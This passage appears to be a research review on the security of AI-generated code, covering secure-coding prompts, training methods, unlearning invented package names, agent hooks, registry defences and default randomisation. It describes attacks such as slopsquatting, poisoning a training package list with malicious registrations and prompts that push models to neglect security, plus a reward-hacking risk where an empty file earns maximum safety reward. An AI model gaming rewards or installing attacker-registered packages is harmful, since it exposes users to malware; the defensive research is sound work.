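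A remedy can seem to improve security just by breaking programs, since a program that doesn't run has little to exploit. For that reason, the better studies measure both whether the code works and whether it is secure:

share that work and are secure = share that work × share of working programs that are secure

Users need the quantity on the left-hand side. A remedy that raises the last term but lowers the middle one may leave them no better off.

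### Telling the model to write secure code

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence in the prompt. Blain and Noiseux, who used a solver to look for flaws in generated code, gave five models standing instructions to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. On an early set of 50 prompts, the share of flagged answers fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer answers out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. Answers about authentication and cryptography improved a little. Answers about memory allocation hardly changed, although the instructions mentioned integer overflow, the relevant kind of flaw.

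All five models are now old, and some of the flaws that remained may not matter on current 64-bit computers.

Safety wording had even less effect on library versions. In PinTrace, the benchmark of 1,000 Python questions, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. The average share of tasks with a vulnerable version across the ten models fell from 50.0% to 49.7%, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. A model can't follow such an instruction if it can't connect a version number with its CVEs.

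The same instruction made some models' code work more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests on 23.6% of a second set of tasks, up from 7.3%, and Kimi-K2.5 rose from 13.5% to 28.7%. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the models chose newer releases, which install more easily on a current version of Python but can still have CVEs.

A general reminder can also lead a model to reason about security without finding the problem. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked the open model QwQ 32B for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. The model inserted the name directly into the page, so any code in the name would run in the visitor's browser. When they told it to write secure code, it trimmed the spaces around the name, which did nothing to stop the attack.

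Exact instructions can work much better, as they did for Claude Opus 4's infrastructure files when the prompt named the scanners' checks. However, a user who can name those checks already knows most of what the model left out.

A tool could supply that knowledge instead. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested one on BaxBench, a benchmark that asks for the server side of a web application, tests whether it works and then attacks it. The experiment covered 28 tasks in three set-ups, one with a direct request to a model and two with a coding agent. This table adds the three together:

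| Security wording in the prompt | Work | Work and are secure | Secure share of those that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 84 | 51 of 84 | 70% |
| Requirements that the tool looked up | 58 of 84 | 49 of 84 | 84% |
| Hints written to match the benchmark's attacks | 67 of 84 | 58 of 84 | 87% |

With the tool, a larger share of the working programs resisted the attacks, but 15 fewer programs worked. The number that both worked and resisted the attacks hardly changed. The hints increased that number, but writing them required knowing the attacks in advance.

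Security reminders can reduce performance even on tasks where security is irrelevant. On ordinary programming problems, a security prompt lowered the solve rate of OpenAI's o3 by 6.2 percentage points and that of o4-mini by 4.1.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Usability as a Weapon* that ordinary-looking demands for convenience can lead a model to neglect unstated security requirements, even on tasks it had previously done safely.

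### Flaws that models recognise but still write

Instructions can help only if models can recognize some of the flaws, and they seem able to recognize many. Blain and Noiseux took 89 answers in which the solver had found a witness and asked the model that wrote each one to review its security. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (78.7%). GPT-4o caught 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own.

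Every one of those answers contained a flaw, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral's perfect score might reflect a tendency to call code vulnerable as much as an ability to detect flaws. The 2024 test in which models distinguished invented package names from real ones is better evidence because it included both.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested models' knowledge of secure coding separately from the code they wrote. They turned 456 published secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers, and compared the scores with results on BaxBench and on CWEval, a benchmark of short functions. Models scored far above chance on the questions. Those that scored higher tended to write more secure code, but the code was consistently less secure than their scores would suggest.

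Some of the programs that failed showed no sign of following the relevant rule. Others followed the rule but were still exploitable, because a rule such as "validate attacker-controlled inputs" doesn't specify what to check or where. On whole web applications, many models failed regardless of security because their programs didn't run.

A model could also review its own draft before the user sees it, but Blain and Noiseux tested only whether models noticed flaws, not whether they could repair them without breaking the program. Letting a model reason first is not enough, since it reduced scanner findings in Claude's output by only about 13% in Shaw's cloud benchmark.

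### Training models to choose safely

Secure-by-default training is meant to make a model write safe code even when users never mention security. A simple training example is a pair of programs that do the same job, one unsafe and one safe. For example, to look up a customer by name, the unsafe program pastes the name into a database command, while the safe one sends the name separately so the database can't run it as part of the command. Training raises the probability of the safe version, and some methods also lower that of the unsafe one. Because the two programs are mostly identical, it helps to focus training on the few tokens that differ.

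Patir and colleagues trace this work back to two systems. SVEN (2023) steered a model towards safe code by putting numerical vectors, learned from curated security fixes, in front of its input. SafeCoder (2024) added security examples to the general training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Real examples with both a flawed and a fixed version are scarce, so later methods mostly generate their own.

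#### Warnings in infrastructure files

GenSIaC (November 2025) applies the idea to infrastructure as code, but it teaches models to warn about an unsafe setting rather than replace it. Li and colleagues collected 11,000 scripts in which the scanner GLITCH had found at least one of nine weaknesses, such as an empty password or a server open to every IP address. For each script, GPT-4 wrote a request that the script could have answered. The team then added a comment beside each unsafe line to name the problem, and trained models to produce the script with its comments. They used another 11,000 examples to train the models to add such comments to existing scripts.

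The team chose warnings because the model often lacks the information needed for a fix. For example, a script that creates an account needs a password, and only the user can say where the real password should come from.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct (P) with the share of weaknesses that receive a warning (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Training raised the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama's score for writing scripts from 0.276 to 0.771, compared with 0.549 for GPT-4 without such training. The scripts also seemed to work better, as the correctness score for brief requests rose from 0.733 to 0.884. However, GPT-4 assigned the correctness scores by reading the scripts, which nobody ran.

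In a side experiment, the team trained CodeLlama only to review scripts. Its review score rose from 0.303 to 0.850, but its score for writing scripts fell slightly, from 0.276 to 0.244. Training it to spot a flaw did not lead it to flag the same flaw in its own output, which fits the gap Patir and colleagues describe.

GenSIaC helps a careful engineer, but it leaves the unsafe value in the file, so it doesn't help someone whose coding agent deploys the file without anyone reading it. The tests also used models from 2023.

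#### Training the reasoning

SecPI, from April 2026, is one of the clearer recent results, partly because its tests attack the finished code instead of scanning it. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out 1,327 security-relevant tasks from a general collection of programming problems. A stronger model, DeepSeek R1, then solved each task under detailed instructions to list possible weaknesses, write the code and revise it. The team trained other models on the tasks, reasoning and solutions but left out the instructions, and these models learned to work through possible weaknesses unprompted. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost under $100.

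On CWEval, the share of QwQ 32B's answers that both worked and were secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. On BaxBench, it rose only from about 18% to 22%. The team had first trained the models on BaxBench's format because the models could barely produce a working application.

On average across four models, the share of working BaxBench programs that were secure rose by 23.3 points after training, but the share of all programs that both worked and were secure rose by only 2.3 points. The second increase can be this small only if few programs worked before training or fewer worked after it. On ordinary programming problems, the change in the share solved ranged from a loss of 6.8% to a gain of 2%.

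The training also carried over to flaws it did not cover. A model trained only on injection flaws became better at avoiding memory errors, and vice versa. The size of these gains is uncertain because the table that reports them contains inconsistent figures. The share of all answers that both work and are secure cannot be higher than the share of working answers that are secure, but the table shows that it is.

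#### Rewards from scanners

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, an automatic judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. This requires no example solutions. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program earns reward for passing tests and loses some of it if a scanner reports serious findings.

If training rewarded only safety, an empty file would earn the maximum reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore adds a second reward for code that is similar, including in length, to what the model wrote before training. This discourages empty answers but may also discourage a safe solution that needs a different structure.

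A model trained this way learns to avoid only the errors its judge detects. Blain and Noiseux report that six widely used analysis tools flagged only two of 90 answers for which the solver had found a witness, both for a risky text-handling function rather than the arithmetic error. The researchers' company makes the analysis tool that runs the solver, and a witness does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Even so, rewards from those six tools would hardly discourage this kind of error. If the error appears in a predictable place in the code, it will probably still appear there after training.

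### Unlearning invented package names

Package names suit automatic training well because a program can check whether a name exists. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used this in a method they call *adaptive unlearning*, which needs no human labels. The model answers programming requests and lists the packages its code needs. The training program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list, then sorts the tokens of the answer into names that exist, names that don't, and everything else. Each group has its own term in the quantity that training minimises:

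L = 1.00 L_keep + 1.25 L_suppress + 1.00 L_anchor

The first term makes the real names more likely. The last one holds the surrounding text near its original form, because without it the model's coding ability deteriorated badly and some answers never ended. For an invented name, the middle term is equivalent to

L_suppress = log(1 + (p_now / p_before)^β)

p_now is the model's current probability of giving the name, p_before is its probability before training, and β controls how strongly training suppresses the name. The term approaches zero as p_now does, so training stops suppressing the name once it is rare. An older technique keeps suppressing it after that point, which can damage the rest of the model.

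When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and training continues. In one comparison, six rewordings per request reduced the final rate of invented names from 10.7% to 3.9%, while ten reduced it only to 6.3%.

| | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names before | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Invented names after | 2.6% | 6.1% |
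| Average coding score before | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score after | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The starting rates are high because the team chose requests that had produced invented names. More importantly, the 40 test requests were rewordings of the 20 tasks used in training. The results show that the model did not just memorise the wording, but it may have learned only which packages suit those 20 tasks. Nobody has tested the trained models on unrelated tasks, where they might invent names almost as often as before.

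The change may also be less targeted than the paper suggests. The team measured how far the smaller model's probabilities moved from their original values, on a scale where 0 means no change. They moved by 1.42 for questions about packages and 0.08 for code, and the paper treats this ratio of about 18 to 1 as evidence of a targeted change. But they also moved by 0.99 for general instructions. The three older methods in the comparison had higher package-to-code ratios, between about 41 and 60 to 1, although they removed fewer invented names.

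#### When an attacker registers the name first

The method treats every registered package name as valid, but an attacker can register new ones. Suppose a model often invents a name and an attacker publishes a malicious package under it. If the package list used for training was made after that, the name moves from the group to suppress to the group to keep, and training makes the model recommend the malicious package more often. Spracklen and colleagues point out that nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, and recommend auditing the package list for such registrations before training.

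An older list would exclude malicious packages registered recently, but it would also teach the model to avoid every genuine package published since. The list could instead include only packages with some evidence of legitimacy beyond their existence, such as a long release history or use by established projects. Attackers can fake some of that evidence, but that takes more work than registering a name.

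### Supplying facts and blocking bad choices

Programs outside the model can use information newer than its training data. For PinTrace, Wang and colleagues looked up each expected library in advance and put a version number in the prompt. They chose the newest release without a known CVE, or the one with the fewest CVEs if every release had some. In another variant, they also described the functions in that version. The test results below come from a separate set of 724 tasks.

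| Prompt | Tasks with a known CVE, average | Tasks with a known CVE, range | Tests passed, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 37%–56% | 6%–49% |
| Told to avoid vulnerable versions | 50% | 37%–55% | 7%–47% |
| Given version numbers | 19% | 11%–28% | 32%–52% |
| Given version numbers and function descriptions | 19% | 12%–27% | 32%–52% |

Supplying version numbers reduced exposure by more than half and made far more programs work. Test pass rates rose by 24 to 39 percentage points for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.4 had already passed 48.6% of the tests without version numbers and fell to 46.7% with them.

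Some exposure remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a CVE, and because models also used libraries missing from the supplied list. A real tool would have the second problem more often, since it cannot identify all the libraries the code will use before the model answers. It would have to check the answer afterwards.

Supplying facts has been less reliable for package names. Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that leave the model unchanged. Five alter how the model picks tokens, one asks it to revise its answer, and one adds relevant retrieved information to the prompt. Retrieval lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

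#### A check that blocks the agent

A coding agent can ignore information in its prompt, but it can't ignore a program that blocks its changes. Sharma and colleagues built YUL as a *hook*, a program that runs automatically whenever the agent is about to change a file or run a command. YUL looks up each dependency the agent is about to declare in that package's registry. If the package does not exist, or the declared version rules out the latest release, YUL blocks the change with a message giving the version to use, and the agent tries again.

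Claude Opus 5.5 tried to declare a stale version in 42 of 180 runs with YUL, and 39 of those 42 runs ended on the latest release. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 52 of the 54 runs with a stale attempt ended on the latest release.

Two of the three Opus failures involved an unusual way of declaring dependencies that YUL didn't read, and in the third the agent kept an older version for compatibility. In the two DeepSeek failures, YUL recommended releases that came out after DeepSeek's training data ended, so DeepSeek treated the releases as nonexistent and the message as planted to manipulate it. This suspicion appeared in 11 DeepSeek runs, though the model usually complied, sometimes after checking. It never appeared in the Opus runs, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user.

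Jha and colleagues observe that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement. With YUL, the model doesn't have to detect a stale version, but it still has to accept the correction.

The experiment measured which versions the agents chose, but did not report whether the finished projects worked. This matters because always requiring the latest release can break a project that needs an older one. When a project had to support Java 7, for example, both agents usually chose an old release of Kotlin because newer ones were incompatible.

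YUL also stops protecting users from an invented package name once an attacker has registered it. The package then exists, so YUL accepts it and makes sure the agent uses its latest release. Tools such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain cover part of this gap by refusing to install packages listed in a malware database, but they can't stop a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

### The newest release or a slightly older one

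Always using the newest release brings in fixes quickly but exposes users to newly published malware. During the 40 minutes when the malicious litellm releases were on PyPI, a tool with YUL's rule would have rejected the previous, harmless release and told the agent to install a malicious one. PinTrace's rule would have failed as well, because a release that was published minutes ago has no CVE.

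Some teams therefore set a *cooldown*, installing a release only after it has been public for several days. Even a one-day cooldown would have avoided the litellm attack. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so a cooldown can work even if no other user falls victim first.

Cooldowns also delay genuine fixes. Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns keep projects on stale versions for longer. They cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, though teams that neglect updates may neglect other precautions too.

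The two policies are compatible if the tool treats urgent fixes separately. It could normally choose the newest release that is at least a few days old, but skip the wait when a release fixes a serious vulnerability listed in an independent advisory. It should not rely on the release notes, because an attacker can write those. None of these experiments tested such a rule with coding agents.

Either policy is likely to be better than using a version recalled from memory. A two-year-old release avoids malware published this week, but it still has any flaws disclosed since it came out.

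### Registries and hosting platforms

Registries can block anyone from publishing under a name that models invent. Unlike training or hooks, this protects everyone, including people who use old models. PyPI's naming rules and npm's placeholder packages already block some of the names that Churilov collected.

Models repeat the names they invent, which makes slopsquatting possible but also makes a short registry blocklist useful. The few names that all of Churilov's models invented account for a large share of the mentions. A registry could not block every invented name, because the 2024 survey alone found more than 200,000 distinct ones and many would suit genuine future projects. An attacker could therefore still use the rarer names, and the registry would need to repeat the survey as new models appear.

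Placeholders can interfere with other defences. A check that tests only whether a package exists may count a placeholder as real. An agent would then install an empty package, which is safer than malware but leaves the code that depends on it broken.

Hosting platforms can also protect users when a generated file leaves a setting out. Amazon blocks public access to new storage buckets by default, whichever model wrote the file, and Supabase's changed default for new tables gives similar protection to many generated web applications.

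Changing to a closed default does not prevent a file from explicitly granting public access, and it can even make such files more likely. Models that learned from older examples may write code that assumes the old, open default. When that code fails, the quickest fix is to grant broad access, and an agent working by trial and error could easily choose it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so it is unclear how much such changes help.

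Platforms can also check what users upload. In 2024, GitHub began blocking uploads to public repositories by default when it recognises a secret in them, unless the user overrides the warning. The check mainly looks for the formats of keys that particular services issue. A database password that a model made up has no such format, so the check would usually miss it.

### Product security laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products with digital elements, including software, in a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a custom-made product. They must also release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The act took effect in December 2024, but these duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

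The manufacturer has these duties whatever tool wrote the code, so it can't excuse an open database by blaming a model. However, the act generally doesn't cover websites that aren't part of such a product. Many of the exposed Lovable applications would probably fall outside it.

Since 29 April 2024, the UK has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras and home routers. Each password must be unique to the device or set by the user. This addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. The rules don't cover ordinary web applications, so they don't apply to most of the passwords that coding agents write.

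A unique password can still be predictable, so manufacturers are also not allowed to base device passwords on a simple counter or on public information, or to use passwords that are otherwise too easy to guess. A manufacturer that asked a model for a new password for each device could break that last condition even if every password were different.

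## Randomising defaults: theory and evidence

A safe default is still predictable, and a flaw that someone later finds in it can expose everyone at once. *Default randomisation* means varying a choice between users or deployments so that an attacker can't guess it or reuse one attack everywhere. The idea is much older than language models, and most of the evidence for it comes from ordinary software.

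### The argument for variety

*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compares computers to living populations, in which a single disease can spread widely if the members are too alike. Manufacturers make computers identical because identical machines are cheaper to produce, maintain and debug. But an attack developed on one machine works on thousands. If attackers had to adapt each attack to its target, only the most valuable targets would be worth the effort.

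Forrest and colleagues proposed randomising only the details that a program's behaviour doesn't depend on, such as where it keeps a value in memory, so that programmers wouldn't have to write each program several times. Programming languages leave many such details open, but compilers usually settle each one the same way every time. The team wanted these details to be random rather than "unspecified but usually constant", a phrase that also describes model defaults well.

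As a demonstration, they modified one of these tools, a compiler, to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to larger blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack relied on the exact distance between two memory locations. The padding added negligible processor time. It came in steps of 8 bytes, so there were eight possible amounts, or 3 bits of entropy, which is enough to break a ready-made attack but not to stop an attacker who can keep guessing.

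Operating systems now routinely use the same idea. *Address-space randomisation* loads a program's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attack that needs a particular address will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Users don't notice, because the program behaves as before.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the argument to whole products. It warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, endangered society. It focused mainly on *cascade failure*, in which each compromised computer attacks others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because they required almost no guesswork about the next machine. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that works on the spares too. The report's publisher, a trade association,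 had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case, but it said the writers had reached their conclusions independently.

### Objections to the monoculture argument

Popularity alone does not explain which software attackers break. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) pointed out that Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server, yet the devastating worms had hit Microsoft's. The article attributed this to poor code and dislike of Microsoft.

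Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, criticised the monoculture argument even though he had helped write the 2003 report. Computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and configuration, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Variety also requires more expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that the staff know less well. Because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, adding a different system can give an intruder another way in.

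The main objection to diversity in Geer and Aucsmith's printed debate, *Monoculture* (2003), was cost. Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design fault grounds one of them.

A 2007 workshop for the US Air Force moved the debate forward by treating configuration mistakes separately from flaws in the software itself. The experts favoured one fixed configuration for every desktop computer, according to Fred Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). Configuration is hard to get right, and specialists can check a single version thoroughly, whereas some of many different versions will almost certainly be wrong. Because identical software has identical flaws, the experts also wanted automatic randomisation beneath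 that configuration, such as address-space randomisation. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) later defended this combination.

### Five libraries and 10,000 deployments

Suppose five libraries do the same job equally well, but one has a serious flaw and nobody knows which. Models could use the same library in all 10,000 new deployments or spread the deployments evenly across the five.

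| | All use one library | Spread evenly over five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number exposed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that nobody is exposed | 80% | 0% |
| Largest possible number exposed | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Varying defaults does not reduce the expected number of exposed deployments. It removes the worst case, but also the likely case in which no deployment is exposed. This is worthwhile only if losing 10,000 deployments at once is more than five times as bad as losing 2,000. That could be true if, for example, the attacker uses the compromised deployments to attack others, or the people repairing them can't keep up.

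Variety also makes attacks less profitable. Suppose each of the five libraries has a different flaw, preparing an attack on one costs $50,000, and each victim is worth $10 to the attacker. If all 10,000 deployments use one library, a single attack brings in $100,000. If the deployments are spread evenly across the five, each attack brings in $20,000, which is less than it cost to prepare. This benefit shrinks as attacks become cheaper to prepare. Ghanem reports that automated systems in a 2025 US government competition found 54 of 63 planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Those systems were built for defence, but attackers can automate the search for flaws too.

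The result is different for a single organisation that runs all five libraries on one network. If each library independently has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% if the organisation ran only one. An intruder who needs only one way in would therefore prefer the varied network, as Schneier's objection implies.

The example also assumes that the libraries are equally likely to have a flaw. If the most popular one had a 5% chance of a flaw and the other four had 20% each, the expected number exposed would be 500 with the popular library and 1,700 with an even spread across all five.

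There may also be too few alternatives to randomise among. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using operating systems from ten vendors would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from a flaw in one, provided that the vendors shared no code. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three. Libraries are more numerous, but several may rely on the same underlying component, and a flaw in it would affect them all.

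### Why separately written programs fail together

Even programs that share no code can have the same flaws. Engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system follows the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two particular versions would both fail on one input in a million.

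In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. 27 programmers at two universities wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification without communicating, and each version was run on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in difficult geometry, caused most of these joint failures. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused some of them of inaccuracy.

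Eckhardt and Lee had already published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on task x. Two versions that different people write separately both fail on that task with probability θ(x)², so across all tasks

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over tasks and Var is the variance. Independence would give only (E[θ])². The variance is positive whenever some tasks are harder than others, so joint failures are then always more common than independence predicts.

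Suppose each version fails half the time on the same 10% of tasks and never on the rest. Each version then fails 5% of the time overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.25% of the time (0.05²). The true figure is 2.5% (0.1 × 0.5²), ten times as high, even though the versions were developed without copying.

Two different methods, A and B, can do better if they find different tasks hard. Ghanem writes the general rule as

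P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance (Cov) is positive when the same tasks are hard for both methods and negative when one method's hard tasks are easy for the other. If A fails half the time on one tenth of the tasks and B fails half the time on a different tenth, they never fail together. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods can, in principle, beat independence in this way. Asking one model the same question twice does not provide a different method.

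### Correlated errors between language models

Using a different model might help if models made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

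Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Two people who both answered wrongly would also pick the same option more than a third of the time. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to an attacker, who can predict a tempting mistake whether a person or a model makes it.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

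The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both how often models fail together and how often their wrong answers match. It takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 5%, and they agree on 60% of those. They then give the same wrong answer on 3% of all questions, and at least one is wrong on 15%, so the score is 20%.

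Agreement can be higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These studies used exam questions, but models also share failures on programming tests. Nogueira and colleagues compared the reliability gained by majority voting with the gain expected if programs failed independently. Votes among three programs from at least two different models achieved 44% of the expected gain, and votes among three from the same model achieved 27%. Overall, reliability rose only from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a vote of five. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed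 value, and attackers often try such inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' result. But Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, whereas Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers matched. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make generated software more or less varied.

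Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. At least two of the 48 versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of imperfect versions from different coding agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

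### Tests of variety in generated programs

Variety can still help when failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 versions and took majority votes. Groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single versions. One very bad version accounted for over half of the single-version failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. A user who already has a typical version therefore gains less than the drop from 387 to 131. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, because at least two of their three members shared a mistake.

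Asking for variety in the prompt achieves little. Nogueira and colleagues tried several prompting strategies, including telling models to write unconventional or creative solutions. Groups of three that mixed strategies achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 41% for groups that used one strategy. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 research by Wu and others in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, and changing the prompt or the sampling settings did not fix this.

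Nogueira and colleagues also describe Galápagos, a 2024 system in which a model rewrites a program into variants that behave identically. The variants gave some protection against compiler bugs, because a bug that corrupts one variant may leave another intact. The researchers did not test the variants against attackers. Such variants would normally keep many of the original's security flaws, such as a missing check on who may read a record, because that omission is part of how the program behaves.

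Variants can also protect a system by running side by side. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues gave the same input to several automatically altered copies of a program and watched for differences in behaviour. They designed the copies so that an input that compromises one should not compromise the others. This works without secrets, but it requires running every copy. It also depends on how the copies are designed, and nothing guarantees that an input that compromises one of a model's answers will not compromise its other answers too.

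Developers could also train models to give more varied answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* propose ways to counter the loss of variety during training. Nogueira and colleagues leave fine-tuning for different failures to future work.

Nobody seems to have tested default randomisation itself, which would mean giving many users deliberately varied libraries, settings or code and measuring how many an attacker could then reach. There is also no published test of assigning users to different models at random. The attack Kordonsky and colleagues describe assumes that the attacker can identify the model family behind an application, and that step would at least matter more with a mixture of models.

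### Which defaults to vary

The case for randomisation is strongest for secrets. Choosing a password from a few candidates adds only a few login attempts to an attack, whereas each additional library requires the attacker to prepare a new one. If a model chose evenly among 60 passwords, its choice would have 5.9 bits of entropy, and an attacker could try all 60. A random 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try, and a standard generator can produce one almost instantly.

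The randomness has to come from the operating system's generator, because models are poor at producing it and raising the temperature does not fix that. The best time to draw the secret is during installation, separately for each deployment, because everyone who used a shared template would get the same random password. Forrest and colleagues likewise expected that introducing variation late, when a program loads, would usually take less effort than having a developer write several versions.

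Settings that have only one safe value should not vary. If storage buckets should be private, defaulting half the users to public access leaves those users unsafe. The Air Force workshop favoured a single expert configuration for this reason.

Some settings, such as the port a database listens on, have many safe values. Randomising the port would make crude automated attacks miss, but an attacker can find it by scanning, and administrators would have to keep track of it. Forrest and colleagues similarly argued that renaming system files would make administration unreasonably difficult without a tool to translate the names.

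For flaws in the code itself, automatic randomisation helps mainly with memory errors. Schneider notes that the techniques available in 2008 did not cover interpreted languages. Models write many web applications in two of these, Python and JavaScript. Randomising memory addresses also would not make a missing access check harder to exploit. Asking models to write the same feature in different ways might remove some recurring flaws, but it could introduce others and would make the code less familiar to reviewers. Until someone tests this, correcting the common pattern is the safer choice, because the same correction works for everyone.

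Varying libraries is the hardest case to judge. An organisation that uses five equivalent libraries has to follow security notices, test updates and train reviewers for all five. A model that uses a wider range of libraries may also choose worse ones or invent more library names, as Spracklen and colleagues found when they compared models. If anyone varies libraries, an ordinary program should pick from a short list that people have vetted.

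The extra maintenance and the benefits also fall on different people. In the example with five libraries, each deployment has a 20% chance of exposure whether or not the others use the same library. A single user therefore takes on extra maintenance without becoming any safer from that flaw, except insofar as smaller groups of victims discourage attackers. Someone responsible for thousands of separate deployments, such as a hosting company or a government, has more reason to care about the worst case, in which they all fail at once. They could reasonably pay for two or three well-maintained alternatives where that would be disastrous, and standardise everywhere else.
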